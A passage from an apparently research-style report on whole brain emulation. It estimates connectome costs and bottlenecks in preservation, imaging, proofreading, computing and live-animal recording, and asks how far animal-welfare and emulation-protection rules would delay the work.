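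A delay matters more if the next stage can't start until the delayed one has finished. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, considers how quickly people could build a human emulation if superintelligent AI did all the non-physical work. It allows 3 to 12 months to learn the rules by which neurons compute and change, 2 to 4 months to test an emulated mouse, and 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain. It describes these steps as "largely serial". Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later found it had missed an important molecule couldn't scan the same brain again. The team would therefore want a working mouse emulation before scanning a human brain.

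Suppose, in the invented schedule, that the human scan finishes in 2044 because it takes three years and can't start until the mouse work ends in 2041. The dates are the same as before, but the mouse work now has no slack, so a two-year delay to it pushes the scan to 2046 and the emulation to 2048. To estimate how long a rule on mouse emulations would delay the project, we need to know which stages have to wait for the mouse work, as well as when each stage is due to finish.

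The real case probably lies between these two versions. A team could build its microscopes and train its staff during the mouse tests, and the memo treats microscope manufacture as work that can proceed in parallel. Teams can also recover lost time. According to GAO's *Best Practice 7*, a slip in a stage without slack need not delay the project if later critical work takes less time than planned. The memo estimates that a one-year human scan would need around 16,000 microscopes, and a three-month scan about four times as many. In the serial version of the example, a team with three times its planned equipment might do the three-year scan in one year and make up the two years it had lost. The rule would then raise the project's cost instead of delaying it, though extra equipment would not shorten the several weeks of chemical preparation.

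Three stages are also a very coarse description of the project, since Schons sees "dozens of sequential dependencies" in it. Evidence from construction suggests that the detail matters. In *Activity networks determine project performance*, Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues (2022) examined 323 schedules from 77 building projects, each with 100 to 16,000 tasks. The critical path, the chain of tasks with no slack, made up a smaller share of the larger schedules. On their figures, a schedule with a hundred times as many tasks has only two or three times as many on its critical path.

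They then counted the tasks that ran late by more than their total slack. The number depended on how readily delay passed from one task to the next, and had no significant relation to their measure of risk on the critical path. If two tasks wait on each task, and more than half of those links pass a delay on, each late task makes more than one other task late on average, and delays can spread through the project. Fewer than 1 per cent of tasks overran their slack in projects below this threshold, compared with as many as 15 per cent in some projects above it.

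These findings are compatible with the slack formula, since a task that overruns its total slack delays the project by definition. But they are a reason not to estimate slack from a chart with only three bars, because small links that the chart omits may cause a delay to the whole project. Builders usually know most of their tasks in advance, but emulation researchers don't, so their charts will probably omit more. GAO adds that when a task slips, the people and equipment booked for later tasks may no longer be available. A laboratory that waits six months for permission to run a mouse model could lose its engineers to other work, and the stage would then slip by more than six months.

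## Preserving, scanning and tracing brains, and building the computers

Researchers can preserve, scan and trace a brain, and build the computers for an emulation, without running a brain model. These stages still affect how long rules on running models would delay the project, because when scanning is slow, the work on running models can be delayed longer without delaying the whole project.

### Preserving a whole brain

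Brain tissue starts to break down within minutes of losing its blood supply. To stop this, researchers wash the blood out of the vessels and pump in an aldehyde, a chemical that links neighbouring proteins and so holds a cell's structures in place. The hard part in a large brain is getting this fixative everywhere. The review *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain* (2026) describes how the vessels fail once blood stops flowing: blockages form inside them, the cells around them swell, the cells in their walls contract, and the walls break down. Any region the fixative misses keeps decaying, and researchers may lose track of every neuron that passes through it.

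Fixed tissue can also change slowly in storage. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation deals with this by adding a cryoprotectant, a kind of antifreeze, after fixation and then keeping the brain very cold. According to the review *Structural brain preservation*, this is the only technique shown to preserve a mammal's connectome, and there is an accepted argument that the brain would keep for at least 100 years. The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images* provides some of the evidence, with images of a pig brain for which the foundation awarded its prize for preserving a large mammal's connectome.

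The latest work tests preservation that starts only after death. Future Timeline (2026) reports that a team from Nectome, a US company, has preserved the fine structure of a whole pig brain with a modified version of the method. The team puts the limit at about 14 minutes from cardiac arrest to the start of washout and fixation, after which clotting does irreversible damage, according to press coverage quoted in the blog post *Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* (2026). In the protocol described in Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026), a surgeon inserts the catheter after roughly ten minutes, which leaves about four minutes before that limit.

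Human brains rarely get such prompt treatment. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating ultrastructural preservation quality in banked brain tissue*, note that imperfect preservation is common in brain banks and can make electron microscope images hard to interpret. Researchers can also let the chemicals soak in, but slowly. In *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains*, the cryoprotectant took about ten months to spread through a whole human brain, and brains frozen too early showed apparent ice crystal damage. A rival approach uses cryoprotectant without fixative. Its human evidence comes from biopsies of one man's brain, according to the critique *Honey I shrunk the brain*, and that brain had been short of oxygen for two days before he died.

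Even so, preservation is unlikely to delay an emulation. It takes months at most, a project needs only a few well-preserved brains, and a brain that lasts a century can be stored until the microscopes are ready. A planned death would make the 14-minute limit much easier to meet, so the main difficulties with human brains are legal.

### Imaging the tissue

To follow a neuron's thinnest branches, researchers need images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) about 10 nanometres across, which electron microscopes can produce. The largest whole-brain connectome so far came from electron microscopy in September 2026. It covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly, including the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), this is the first fly map with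 the neck intact, so researchers can trace a circuit from the eyes to the legs.

The team cut the male fly's nervous system, which is the size of a poppy seed, into 66 pieces. They scanned the surface of each piece, shaved off a layer about one ten-thousandth the width of a hair, and scanned again (UKRI, *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, 2026). Seven microscopes ran for 13 months and produced 160 trillion voxels from 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome of the Drosophila male*, 2025).

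A mouse brain is about 500 cubic millimetres. At the fly team's pace, one microscope would take roughly 46,000 years to image it. The research funder Wellcome allowed 20 electron microscopes for five years, or 100 microscope-years, in its 2023 plan for a mouse connectome. Mouse neurons are thicker than fly neurons, so the images can be a little coarser, but most of the reduction in time has to come from much faster microscopes.

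Expansion microscopy uses light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. Light microscopes can't separate details closer together than about 200 nanometres, so researchers first swell the tissue with a polymer. If the tissue swells to twenty times its original width, 200 nanometres in the swollen tissue corresponds to 10 in the original, which is fine enough for tracing. Researchers can also stain the tissue with dyes that mark receptors, neurotransmitters and other molecules. The dyes give clues to how a neuron behaves, whereas electron microscopes produce only greyscale images.

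The drawback is that twentyfold expansion in every direction multiplies the volume by 8,000, so a mouse brain the size of a large pea would swell to about four litres. Researchers haven't yet shown they can do this at scale. According to HigherGov, a website that lists government grants, one project aims to expand pieces larger than a cubic millimetre sixteenfold, about ten times beyond the current state of the art.

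### Tracing and proofreading

Once the images are aligned, software traces each neuron through them. For the fly, Berg and colleagues used flood-filling networks, which start from a point inside a neuron and spread outwards until they reach its edge. Other software detected synapses, but about 18 per cent of those it reported were false, and it missed about 19 per cent of the real ones.

People then spent an estimated 44 person-years correcting the tracing of 166,691 neurons. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour per neuron, close to the 20 to 30 minutes that Schons gives for a fly neuron. The map still has gaps. The software found 312 million places where a neuron receives a signal, but only 42 per cent of them are on a proofread neuron. The rest are mostly on small fragments that nobody has attached to anything. Both ends of a connection belong to proofread neurons in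 about 40 per cent of cases, which fits UKRI's count of 124 million connections. This is as good as or better than earlier fly maps, and researchers can learn a great deal from it, but an emulation built from it would have to omit the other 60 per cent of connections or guess where they go.

A mouse neuron is much bigger and has many more branches. Schons says that proofreading one can take 40 hours or more, so proofreading is the obvious place to cut the cost of a connectome. There are two main ways to do this.

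One is better software, such as PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025 and trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked. When two fragments might belong together, it scores how closely the joined shape resembles a real neuron and rejects implausible joins. Schons reports that it cuts human proofreading about 80-fold.

The other is to make neurons easier to tell apart. Researchers at E11 Bio, a non-profit organisation, use genetic techniques to make each neuron produce its own random combination of proteins, called a barcode. Antibodies then stain each protein a different colour. Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, describes a demonstration with 18 proteins, each either present or absent, which gives $2^{18}$, or 262,144, possible barcodes. A mouse has 70 million neurons, so many would share a barcode, but this matters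 only when the software might confuse them. If every barcode were equally likely, a tangle of 1,000 neurons would contain about two matching pairs. Earlier methods coloured neurons with fluorescent proteins and could produce only a few hundred distinguishable hues (E11 Bio, 2025).

A neuron has to be alive to make barcode proteins, so researchers must introduce the genes before the animal dies. They can do this to a mouse, but doing it to a human donor would mean giving a living person gene therapy solely to map their brain later. Unless someone finds a way to label dead tissue equally well, a human connectome will probably depend on better software.

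### The price of a mouse connectome

The goal in Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* was a whole mouse connectome within 10 to 15 years. Manual proofreading alone would have taken about 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. Schons estimates from Wellcome's figures that the full project would take up to 17 years, but now thinks a mouse connectome could be possible in about five years for $100 million.

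Schons's figures match a goal that E11 Bio had already set. Payne predicted in December 2024 that a mouse connectome could be possible in five years at a hundredth of the cost, and Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* gives E11 Bio's target as $100 million. Payne's article also breaks down the expected savings by source. The dollar figures in the last column were calculated by applying his percentages and multiples to Wellcome's costs.

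| Step | Wellcome's 2023 estimate | E11 Bio's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million over 5 years | A tenth of the cost, or $20–30 million |
| Aligning and tracing | $800 million over 2 years | 10 to 100 times cheaper, or $8–80 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion over 7 to 15 years | Almost none |
| Storing the raw images | Over $1 billion, if kept in the cloud | Avoided by compressing images as they arrive |

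The first two savings bring the cost to between $28 million and $110 million, so $100 million is a reasonable total if proofreading and storage cost almost nothing. But that total depends on every part of the plan working. If the team had to keep all its raw images, storage alone would cost ten times the budget. If proofreading cost even 1 per cent of Wellcome's estimate, it would add $70–210 million.

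PATHFINDER's 80-fold saving would not be enough either, since proofreading would still cost $90–260 million. This fits Schons's less optimistic estimate, later in the same essay, that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. He expects later ones to cost tens of millions, because the laboratory would already own the microscopes.

Wellcome's starting estimate may also have been too low. Its 100,000 person-years come to about three hours per neuron, far less than 40, and its $7–21 billion comes to $100–300 per neuron. Schons says that proofreading a rodent neuron currently costs about $1,000. At that price, proofreading a mouse brain would cost $70 billion, and even an 80-fold saving would leave a cost of almost $900 million. The three methods have still probably cut the cost of a mouse connectome by billions of dollars. The $100 million figure is best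 read as a team's target if all its methods work, and a first connectome could easily cost several times as much.

### Where the mouse projects stand

No one has mapped a whole mouse brain. The most detailed large map covers one cubic millimetre, mostly from the part of the brain that handles vision. It contains more than half a billion connections (Princeton University, 2025). The map came from MICrONS, a programme that the US government began in 2016 with $100 million (Zimmer, 2025). The money also paid for recordings of the living mouse, and people are still proofreading the map. E11 Bio hopes to map about 500 times as much tissue for the same sum.

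The largest current effort is BRAIN CONNECTS, run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to NINDS, the NIH institute for neurological disorders, the programme's first round comprised 11 grants worth about $150 million over five years. One grant, recorded in NIH's *BRAIN CONNECTS* (2024), pays a Harvard team to image a fiftieth of a mouse brain, 10 cubic millimetres around the hippocampus, a region important for memory. Another, which the NIH lists as running until August 2028, pays the Allen Institute to develop electron microscopy that could image the whole mouse brain. According to Schons, the programme aims to have the infrastructure to make a complete mouse map by 2033. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *From the BRAIN Director* says only that the work will take many years.

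E11 Bio's *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience* shows a sparse set of neurons traced through 10 million cubic microns (0.01 cubic millimetres) of mouse hippocampus. A whole mouse brain is 50,000 times larger. Payne planned to increase the volume tenfold each year. If the team keeps to that pace from mid-2026, it will reach a whole brain in early 2031, more than a year later than he originally predicted. It will also have to trace every neuron in the tissue instead of a sparse selection.

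At least one leading laboratory has decided against making another giant brain map. Davi Bock's team took the 21 million images used for the 2024 connectome of a female fly brain. According to The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026), Bock plans to use his microscopes for smaller comparative projects that other researchers request. These projects will probably help biology in general more than emulation.

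Completing a whole mouse connectome by the end of 2029 would require almost everything to go right. The early or middle 2030s seem more likely. Better AI could bring the date forward by speeding up proofreading, which consists of looking at images on a computer, but it will help less with staining, cutting and imaging. As proofreading gets faster, imaging will probably become the slowest step.

### A human connectome

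A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Schons multiplies his cost estimates for a mouse connectome by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome and tens of billions for each later one. The multiplier may be too low for imaging, which depends on brain volume. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the work by Zanichelli and colleagues, lists the mouse brain as 10,000 times the volume of a fly's and the human brain as 30 million times, so a human brain is 3,000 times the volume of a mouse's.

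Scanning would also produce an enormous amount of data. Schons gives 500 petabytes for a mouse, and Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* puts a human connectome at hundreds of exabytes (an exabyte is a thousand petabytes). Nobody would want to store all of it, so software would have to trace neurons almost as fast as the microscopes produced images.

These costs assume today's prices for microscopes and storage. Schons thinks an entire human emulation could cost tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s, less than his figure for the first connectome alone, so he must expect prices to keep falling. The first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a price of about one cent per neuron.

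Less detailed maps of the human brain will arrive sooner. *The Extremely Brilliant Brain*, a project based in France, has already imaged a whole human brain with X-rays at microscopic resolution, but the images are far too coarse to show synapses. The Allen Institute has a project to map axons, the long fibres that carry signals between neurons, and ultimately hopes to cover the complete human brain. An axon map would help with an emulation, but researchers would still need the synapses at each end.

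### Building the computers

Running a brain model takes a lot of memory and not much arithmetic. The computer stores each neuron's current state, properties and synapse strengths. At each step it fetches some of this data, does a few simple calculations, and writes the results back. The calculations are quick, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data, a problem engineers call the memory wall.

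Schons estimates that a mouse model with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20 GPUs, the chips that most AI systems run on. Together they would need one to two terabytes of memory. If the model updated a thousand times for each second of the mouse's life and read all its memory each time, each chip would have to read 50 to 100 terabytes every second, much more than current chips can. Programmers avoid most of this by reading a synapse's numbers only when the sending neuron fires, but then the chip has to jump around its memory, which is also slow.

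Links between chips cause a further delay. A neuron can connect to thousands of others, and in a large model many of those will be on other chips, so signals have to travel through cables. According to Schons, the Fudan model ran far slower than a real brain mainly because its chips were waiting for messages from one another. Adding chips gives a model more memory and computing power, but more of the signals then have to travel between chips.

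A model of a fly brain fits on a gaming computer, but Schons estimates that a human model with simple neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs and one to three petabytes of memory. The Allen Institute expects a human emulation to need something like an entire data centre. That is expensive, but the Fudan team used 14,000 GPUs in 2024, and companies build larger clusters for AI.

The estimate depends heavily on how much detail an emulation needs. Schons allows 1 to 100 kilobytes for a neuron with 100 to 10,000 adjustable numbers, or about ten bytes per number. If neurons this simple are good enough, the computers for a human emulation more or less exist already. With a million numbers per neuron, as in detailed models, a human emulation would need about 860 petabytes, several hundred times the memory of the simple version, and millions of GPUs to hold it. Hardware could then still be the last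 thing to arrive, as it was in more than half of the successful scenarios in Sandberg's main forecast.

In either case, emulation researchers have little influence over the date. Companies develop faster memory and better links because AI systems need them too, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that brain modellers have moved from specialised supercomputers to more widely available chips. A rule that stopped all brain emulation would hardly change how many GPUs the world makes. Chips designed only for brain models would be an exception, since companies might not invest in them if nobody could use them. Such chips could save money, but the estimates for simple neurons don't depend on them.

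### The welfare rules that do apply

The remaining welfare questions at these stages concern the animals and people who supply the brains. Researchers kill one animal for each connectome and more to develop the methods, but the numbers are small for animal research. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* suggests scanning between 5 and 20 insects to see how individuals differ. Barcoding adds a procedure on the living animal, so where the law protects mice, a laboratory will need approval for that as well as for the killing. Laboratories already get such approvals for other experiments. A stricter law on animal research could slow the mapping of mice and larger mammals, but that delay would not depend on concern for emulations.

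For human brains, the main requirements are consent and a lawful death. The man whose brain appears in *The Extremely Brilliant Brain* gave written consent before he died of pancreatic cancer, and the team obtained his brain under French law on body donation. *Evolution of hierarchical phase-contrast tomography on the European Synchrotron beamlines* also describes his donation as a voluntary act of free consent. Consent to a brain scan doesn't obviously include consent to a running copy of one's brain. If a law required separate consent for that, researchers might be unable to use brains already donated, but they could ask new donors long before a human scan was affordable.

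End-of-life rules affect the tissue more directly. Starting fixation before death would kill the donor, so a team must wait until a doctor can lawfully declare death and then finish its preparations within the 14 minutes. An assisted death makes this easier to plan but can add legal formalities. *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a woman who died at home by assisted suicide. An independent physician had to establish that her death was not natural, and the police and public prosecutor then had to release her body. The body reached the pathology department and was cooled within six hours, and the autopsy took place 20 hours after death. Synapses were still visible under the electron microscope, but the tissue around them was full of small holes.

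That brain would probably have been a poor choice for a connectome. But part of the delay was an overnight wait for the autopsy, and a team with a surgeon at the bedside might do much better if local law allowed it. Hoodline reports that Nectome is preparing to offer its method to terminally ill people. A generic human emulation needs only a few excellent brains, so one country with suitable laws would be enough. Anyone who wants their own brain preserved has a harder problem, because they may live in a country without such laws.

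### Which stages hold the project back

How much welfare rules would delay research at these stages depends on the animal. For a fly, none of the stages is a serious bottleneck, because researchers have several connectomes and the computers are cheap. A rule that held up running fly emulations would therefore delay the research, except for any time researchers would have spent waiting for other missing data anyway, especially recordings of living flies.

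For a mouse, imaging and proofreading are both possible bottlenecks, and they are likely to take until the 2030s. If a regulator started now and spent two years deciding whether to license mouse emulations, it would finish before the connectome was complete. For a human, scanning is a bottleneck mainly because of its price, and computers may become another if emulations need detailed models of neurons. Preservation is not a bottleneck for any of these animals, provided researchers can find a few suitable human donors.

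Researchers could continue all this work while waiting for permission to run a model, or even if running one were banned. Of the rules proposed to protect emulations, only a ban as broad as Metzinger's could stop the scan of a human brain. A one-year delay to the scan could delay the emulation by a full year.

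## Recording from living animals

Before any emulation runs, researchers have to record from living brains, and animal-welfare law already applies to this stage. It is also one of the main bottlenecks. Schons expects software to take over most proofreading soon, but thinks that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain infeasible over the same period. Recording from living animals is therefore a real case for examining how much welfare rules slow important research.

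### Why a connectome is not enough

Zanichelli and colleagues explain that a connectome leaves out much of how neurons behave, partly because electron microscope images show little about the receptors at a synapse or the channels in a neuron's membrane. These molecules help determine the strength of an incoming signal and whether the neuron fires in response, so two neurons with similar shapes and connections could behave quite differently.

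Neurons also influence one another without synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated neurons in the heads of *C. elegans* worms and filmed how the others responded, measuring 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from what one would predict from the connectome, because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they share no synapse with.

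Recording activity without interfering also can't always show which neurons drive which. Suppose neuron B always fires just after neuron A. A may drive B, or a third neuron may drive both and reach A slightly sooner. The recording fits both explanations, but a model built on the wrong one will mispredict B whenever something affects A alone. Researchers can test this by switching A on and seeing whether B fires. A connectome rules out some explanations, but Zanichelli and colleagues say that many different model settings can still produce the same recorded activity. They say that experiments of this kind determine the settings with far less data than recording alone.

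Testing every neuron this way is realistic only in animals with far fewer neurons than a mouse. Stimulating each of a mouse's 70 million neurons once, at one per second, would take more than two years, about as long as a mouse lives. Researchers would instead have to test a sample of each type of neuron and assume that the rest of that type behaves the same way.

### What the methods demand of the animal

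The most precise method is the patch clamp, in which a researcher seals a glass pipette onto a neuron's membrane and measures the current directly. It captures events lasting millionths of a second, but only in one or a few cells at a time, and usually only for minutes or hours. To use it on a worm, researchers have to hold the animal still and cut through its outer layer.

Electrode arrays, which are thin needles with hundreds or thousands of contacts, record from more neurons. The best can follow several thousand at once. A surgeon implants them through the skull, and they can work for months or even years. But they detect only neurons close to the needle and damage the tissue they pass through, so enough needles to cover a whole brain would do far too much harm.

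Calcium imaging records many more neurons. Calcium rushes into a neuron when it fires, so researchers give the animal a gene for a protein that glows when it binds calcium, and film the glow. They can breed animals that carry the gene, which may take months or years, or inject the brain with a virus carrying the gene and wait up to several weeks. A mouse then needs an operation to fit a clear window in its skull. Researchers usually hold its head still under the microscope, though they can mount a small microscope on its head instead. Worms and young zebrafish are transparent, so they need no surgery, but most experiments still restrain them.

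Calcium imaging typically captures 1 to 30 images a second, and many neurons fire faster than that. Voltage imaging uses proteins that sit in the neuron's membrane and respond directly to its voltage, so it can pick out single spikes. But these proteins glow faintly, and the strong light they need damages cells, so most sessions last only minutes. One team has imaged 25,000 to 33,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish more than 200 times a second, but published data from only one fish.

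Researchers use optogenetics to switch neurons on and off. They add a gene for a light-sensitive channel or pump, then shine light on the neurons they want to control. The animal needs much the same preparation as for calcium imaging. Researchers can combine the two methods, although the light used to control neurons may interfere with the light used to record them. The best systems can target single neurons in mice, but most zebrafish experiments still target whole regions.

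### How much of a brain researchers can record

No one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once. The coverage figures below come mainly from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Best coverage at single-neuron resolution | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | About half of its neurons | The body bends and twists, so software loses track of neurons |
| Fruit fly | Tens of thousands of neurons | An opaque covering over the brain |
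| Larval zebrafish | About 80 per cent of the brain | Imaging is slow and misses the deepest cells |
| Mouse | About a million neurons in the cortex, or 1.4 per cent of the brain | Light doesn't reach deep enough |
| Human | Tiny patches, in hospital patients | Size, and the surgery involved |

These figures overstate the quality of the data because the recordings are short. One of the largest worm datasets combines about 60 animals, each filmed for 16 minutes. In every species, recordings are at least 100 to 1,000 times shorter than the animal's lifespan. They also miss most of the brain's chemistry. Researchers have working sensors for about 12 to 15 of the slower chemical signals, but a zebrafish brain contains more than 100 neuropeptides, which are only one class of these signals.

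Depth is the main limit on recording from a mouse's brain. The best microscopes can image up to 1.3 millimetres into the tissue, but the brain is several millimetres deep. Speed is also a limit. Schons says researchers can record a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Recording all 70 million neurons 200 times a second would take 14 billion, which is 700 times as many. There may be a physical ceiling on how many neurons can be recorded at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

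Mammal brains can't be recorded as completely as those of small animals, so researchers hope to deduce what a mammal's neurons do from a scan, an idea raised in the 2008 roadmap. They would learn the rules from small animals and then apply them to scans of mammals. If this works, a mouse emulation will need only a sample of recordings from living animals. Schons calls the approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored. Until someone shows that it works, recording is more likely than scanning to delay a mouse emulation.

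The Janelia Research Campus, a laboratory near Washington, D.C., is choosing its animals with these limits in mind. Gerry Rubin, a biologist who helped create Janelia, told Hamilton (2026) that understanding a whole brain requires seeing all its neurons fire at once, which is hard in a fly. Janelia is now ending its rodent research and moving to *Danionella*, a small fish. The Transmitter reports that Janelia chose it because adults stay translucent, while zebrafish are clear only as larvae. An adult has about 650,000 neurons, according to another report by Hamilton (2026), roughly eight times as many as the larval zebrafish that Janelia has already recorded. Animal law protects adult fish too, so switching from mice to *Danionella* does not let Janelia escape regulation.

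### The zebrafish that researchers recorded and then scanned

The best example of this stage is the recording of a larval zebrafish in the joint project of Janelia, Harvard and Google, described in *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025). The fish was six days old and carried a gene for a calcium-sensitive protein. Researchers paralysed it with a toxin, embedded it in a small chamber and attached glass pipettes to its tail to pick up the nerve signals it produced when it tried to swim. A projector moved patterns beneath the fish in response to those signals, so it could swim in a virtual world without moving.

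The session lasted about two hours and covered nine conditions. In one, the screen flashed between light and dark to startle the fish. In another, the pattern drifted for 15 minutes whatever the fish did, so that researchers could see its brain activity as it gave up trying to swim. They recorded the activity of 71,721 neurons about once a second.

Lueckmann and colleagues explain what stopped them from collecting more data. Light damage limited how long they could record. The microscope could scan only a limited amount each second, so they gave up speed to distinguish individual cells and recorded about 100 times too slowly to follow the fastest neurons. Some cells on the underside of the brain were too deep to see. Electron microscopy was so expensive and laborious that they completed both the recording and the microscopy for only one fish. Zebrafish brains differ, so a model trained on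 this one will probably predict others less well.

Getting this far took hundreds of attempts and has cost more than $10 million since 2019, according to Schons, who expects later datasets to be much cheaper. The team also had to match the recording to the wiring. In 2025 it had good preliminary matches for about 45,000 cells. Chen (2026) reports in *Connectivity and Dynamics Across an Entire Vertebrate Brain* that researchers can now look up both activity and connections for a majority of the fish's neurons.

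The map is usable but not yet fully proofread. Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* page gives about 140,000 neurons and estimates that proofreading will take about 35 person-years in total. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced the release of a preliminary version in September 2026. Laboratories can request the data now if they agree not to submit papers on it before December 2027.

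The new neuron count also casts doubt on the usual coverage figure of 80 per cent. If the fish has 140,000 neurons, the 71,721 recorded are about half of them. The two counts may not cover quite the same tissue, because the electron microscope imaged more of the animal than the recording did. Even so, the most complete recording of a vertebrate brain may have missed a large share of its neurons.

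### Which animals the law protects

According to an article carried by MacSurfer, even the strictest laboratory standards place few restrictions on research with invertebrates. The main exception is cephalopods, such as octopuses, which EU and British law protect. Worms and flies, the first two animals in the emulation series, have no such protection, so researchers can record from, perturb and kill as many as they like without a welfare licence.

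In the EU, Directive 2010/63 protects all live vertebrates used in research. Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 has almost the same scope. Both cover young fish once they can feed independently. For zebrafish in normal laboratory conditions, EU guidance puts this at about five days after fertilisation.

The United States has two overlapping sets of animal welfare rules. The Animal Welfare Act excludes cold-blooded animals, as well as rats and mice bred for research. The Public Health Service, which includes the NIH, has a separate policy that covers all live vertebrates but applies only to research it funds. A privately funded laboratory could therefore experiment on mice without a federally required welfare review, although many follow the policy anyway.

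| Animal | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm or fly | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Larval zebrafish | Protected once it can feed itself | Protected once it can feed itself | Under funding rules, once hatched |
| Adult fish | Protected | Protected | Under funding rules |
| Laboratory-bred mouse | Protected | Protected | Under funding rules |
| Monkey | Protected | Protected | Under the Act and funding rules |

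The experiment on the fish in the joint dataset would have needed a licence in Europe, because the fish was six days old and had been eating since day four. In the United States, Janelia's animal care committee approved the experiment. A European team could avoid the licence by using four-day-old larvae, but would lose some of the behaviour that makes the animal useful. Zebrafish start to show simple learning, such as ignoring a repeated stimulus, at about five days.

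### How long permission takes

Under the EU directive, a national authority has 40 working days, or about eight weeks, to decide on a complete application. If the project is complex, it can extend this once by up to 15 working days. An authorisation can last up to five years, and the team needs further approval during that time only if it makes a change that could leave the animals worse off. Britain uses the same time limits and also licenses projects for up to five years. It also requires a personal licence for each researcher who carries out the procedures, and a licence for the establishment.

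American law sets no deadline for approving a research protocol. A committee at the researcher's own institution reviews each one, so the speed of approval depends on how often the committee meets, how many changes it asks for and how quickly the researcher makes them. Under the funding rules, the committee must review each protocol again in full at least every three years.

The European limits apply only once the application is complete, so they exclude any weeks researchers have already spent drafting it and taking it through their institution's own review. The eight-week limit is about 3 per cent of a five-year project, and the extended 11-week limit is about 4 per cent. If preparation and review took six months altogether, and the laboratory could do nothing useful in the meantime, a five-year project would take a tenth longer. In practice the team could spend part of the wait building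 its microscope or writing software.

### Plans to reduce animal experiments

A law that ended recordings from live animals would set this research back far more than one that made researchers wait for a licence. The EU directive aims to replace all animal experiments once this is scientifically possible, but it sets no date.

The more recent plans concentrate on product testing, and none of their targets covers zebrafish recordings made to understand the brain. Britain's strategy of November 2025 aims eventually to limit the use of animals in science to exceptional circumstances, but its dated targets concern particular tests. One is to cut the use of dogs and monkeys in certain drug studies by at least 35 per cent by 2030. The US Food and Drug Administration's April 2025 plan is to reduce animal testing of new drugs, starting with antibody treatments. The European Commission's roadmap covers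 chemical safety assessments.

The NIH plan is the most relevant to basic neuroscience because the agency funds so much of it. In 2025 the NIH said it would prioritize research methods based on human biology and stop issuing funding calls exclusively for animal models. Researchers can still apply for grants to record from mice or fish, but they may face stronger competition from work on human cells and computer models. Losing a grant is a bigger threat than the wait for approval because it could delay a recording project by years.

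These plans could both help and hinder emulation research. Accurate virtual animals could eventually replace many real ones, and policies that favour computer models might help fund them. But in a talk reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg said that scientists can't test on virtual animals until they have accurate ones, and that building those will probably require tests on real animals. Sloat, in *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*, is more definite that the research will need test animals. A government that banned recordings from mice to encourage virtual mice would cut off the data needed to build them.

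### How much of the slowness comes from law

Physical differences between animals seem to affect recording much more than legal protection does. The larval zebrafish has the best coverage of any animal, although the law protects it from a few days old. Worms and flies have no such protection, so recordings of them should be well ahead if permission were the main obstacle, but researchers still can't record a complete worm. The comparison is rough, since zebrafish larvae are transparent and hold still more easily.

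An 11-week wait for approval would also be a small part of the zebrafish project, at 3 per cent of the about seven years it has run. The delays its researchers describe come from light damage, slow microscopes, failed attempts and the labour of proofreading. Equipment is also expensive, with a typical microscope for imaging living mouse brains costing more than $500,000.

Some of the delay comes from how scientists share data. Experts told Zanichelli and colleagues that they thought less than 5 per cent of existing recordings were publicly available, and brain modellers named the shortage of clean, consistent datasets as one of their main problems. Sharing more recordings would speed up the research without using more animals.

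For worms and flies, welfare law causes none of the delay at this stage. For fish and mice, a reasonable estimate is that it adds a few per cent to the length of a project, and perhaps a tenth in a bad case. It could add more if an approval limited the number of animals too tightly. European regulators expect researchers to use as few animals as they can, and a team may not know when it applies that it will need hundreds of attempts. It would then have to ask for permission to use more animals partway through the project.

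The law will probably matter more for larger mammals. Monkeys have stronger legal protection than mice almost everywhere, and the public is more opposed to experiments on them. In humans, researchers can record single neurons only in patients who are already having brain surgery or treatment, and no ethics committee is likely to let them alter a healthy person's neurons and open the skull just to build a model. Even with permission, they could see only the outermost millimetre or so of the brain. A human emulation will therefore have to rely on what researchers learn from animals about how structure determines activity, so a ban on animal recordings could delay it much longer than any wait for a licence would.

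## First runs: test simulations and fitting a model to data

Researchers run brain models long before anyone has an emulation to announce. They do it to test supercomputers, to check their ideas about a circuit and, above all, to find the values that scans and recordings don't provide. These runs can begin within days of a new connectome. Google announced the map of the male fly's nervous system on 3 September 2026. Four days later, nobody had announced a fly emulation, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, software engineers were already showing models of the nervous system that they were training to play the video games Doom and Super Mario 64.

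A rule that protects emulations has to specify which of these early runs it covers. The runs range from a single neuron to as many neurons as a human brain has, but size is a poor guide to the risk.

### Brain-sized test simulations

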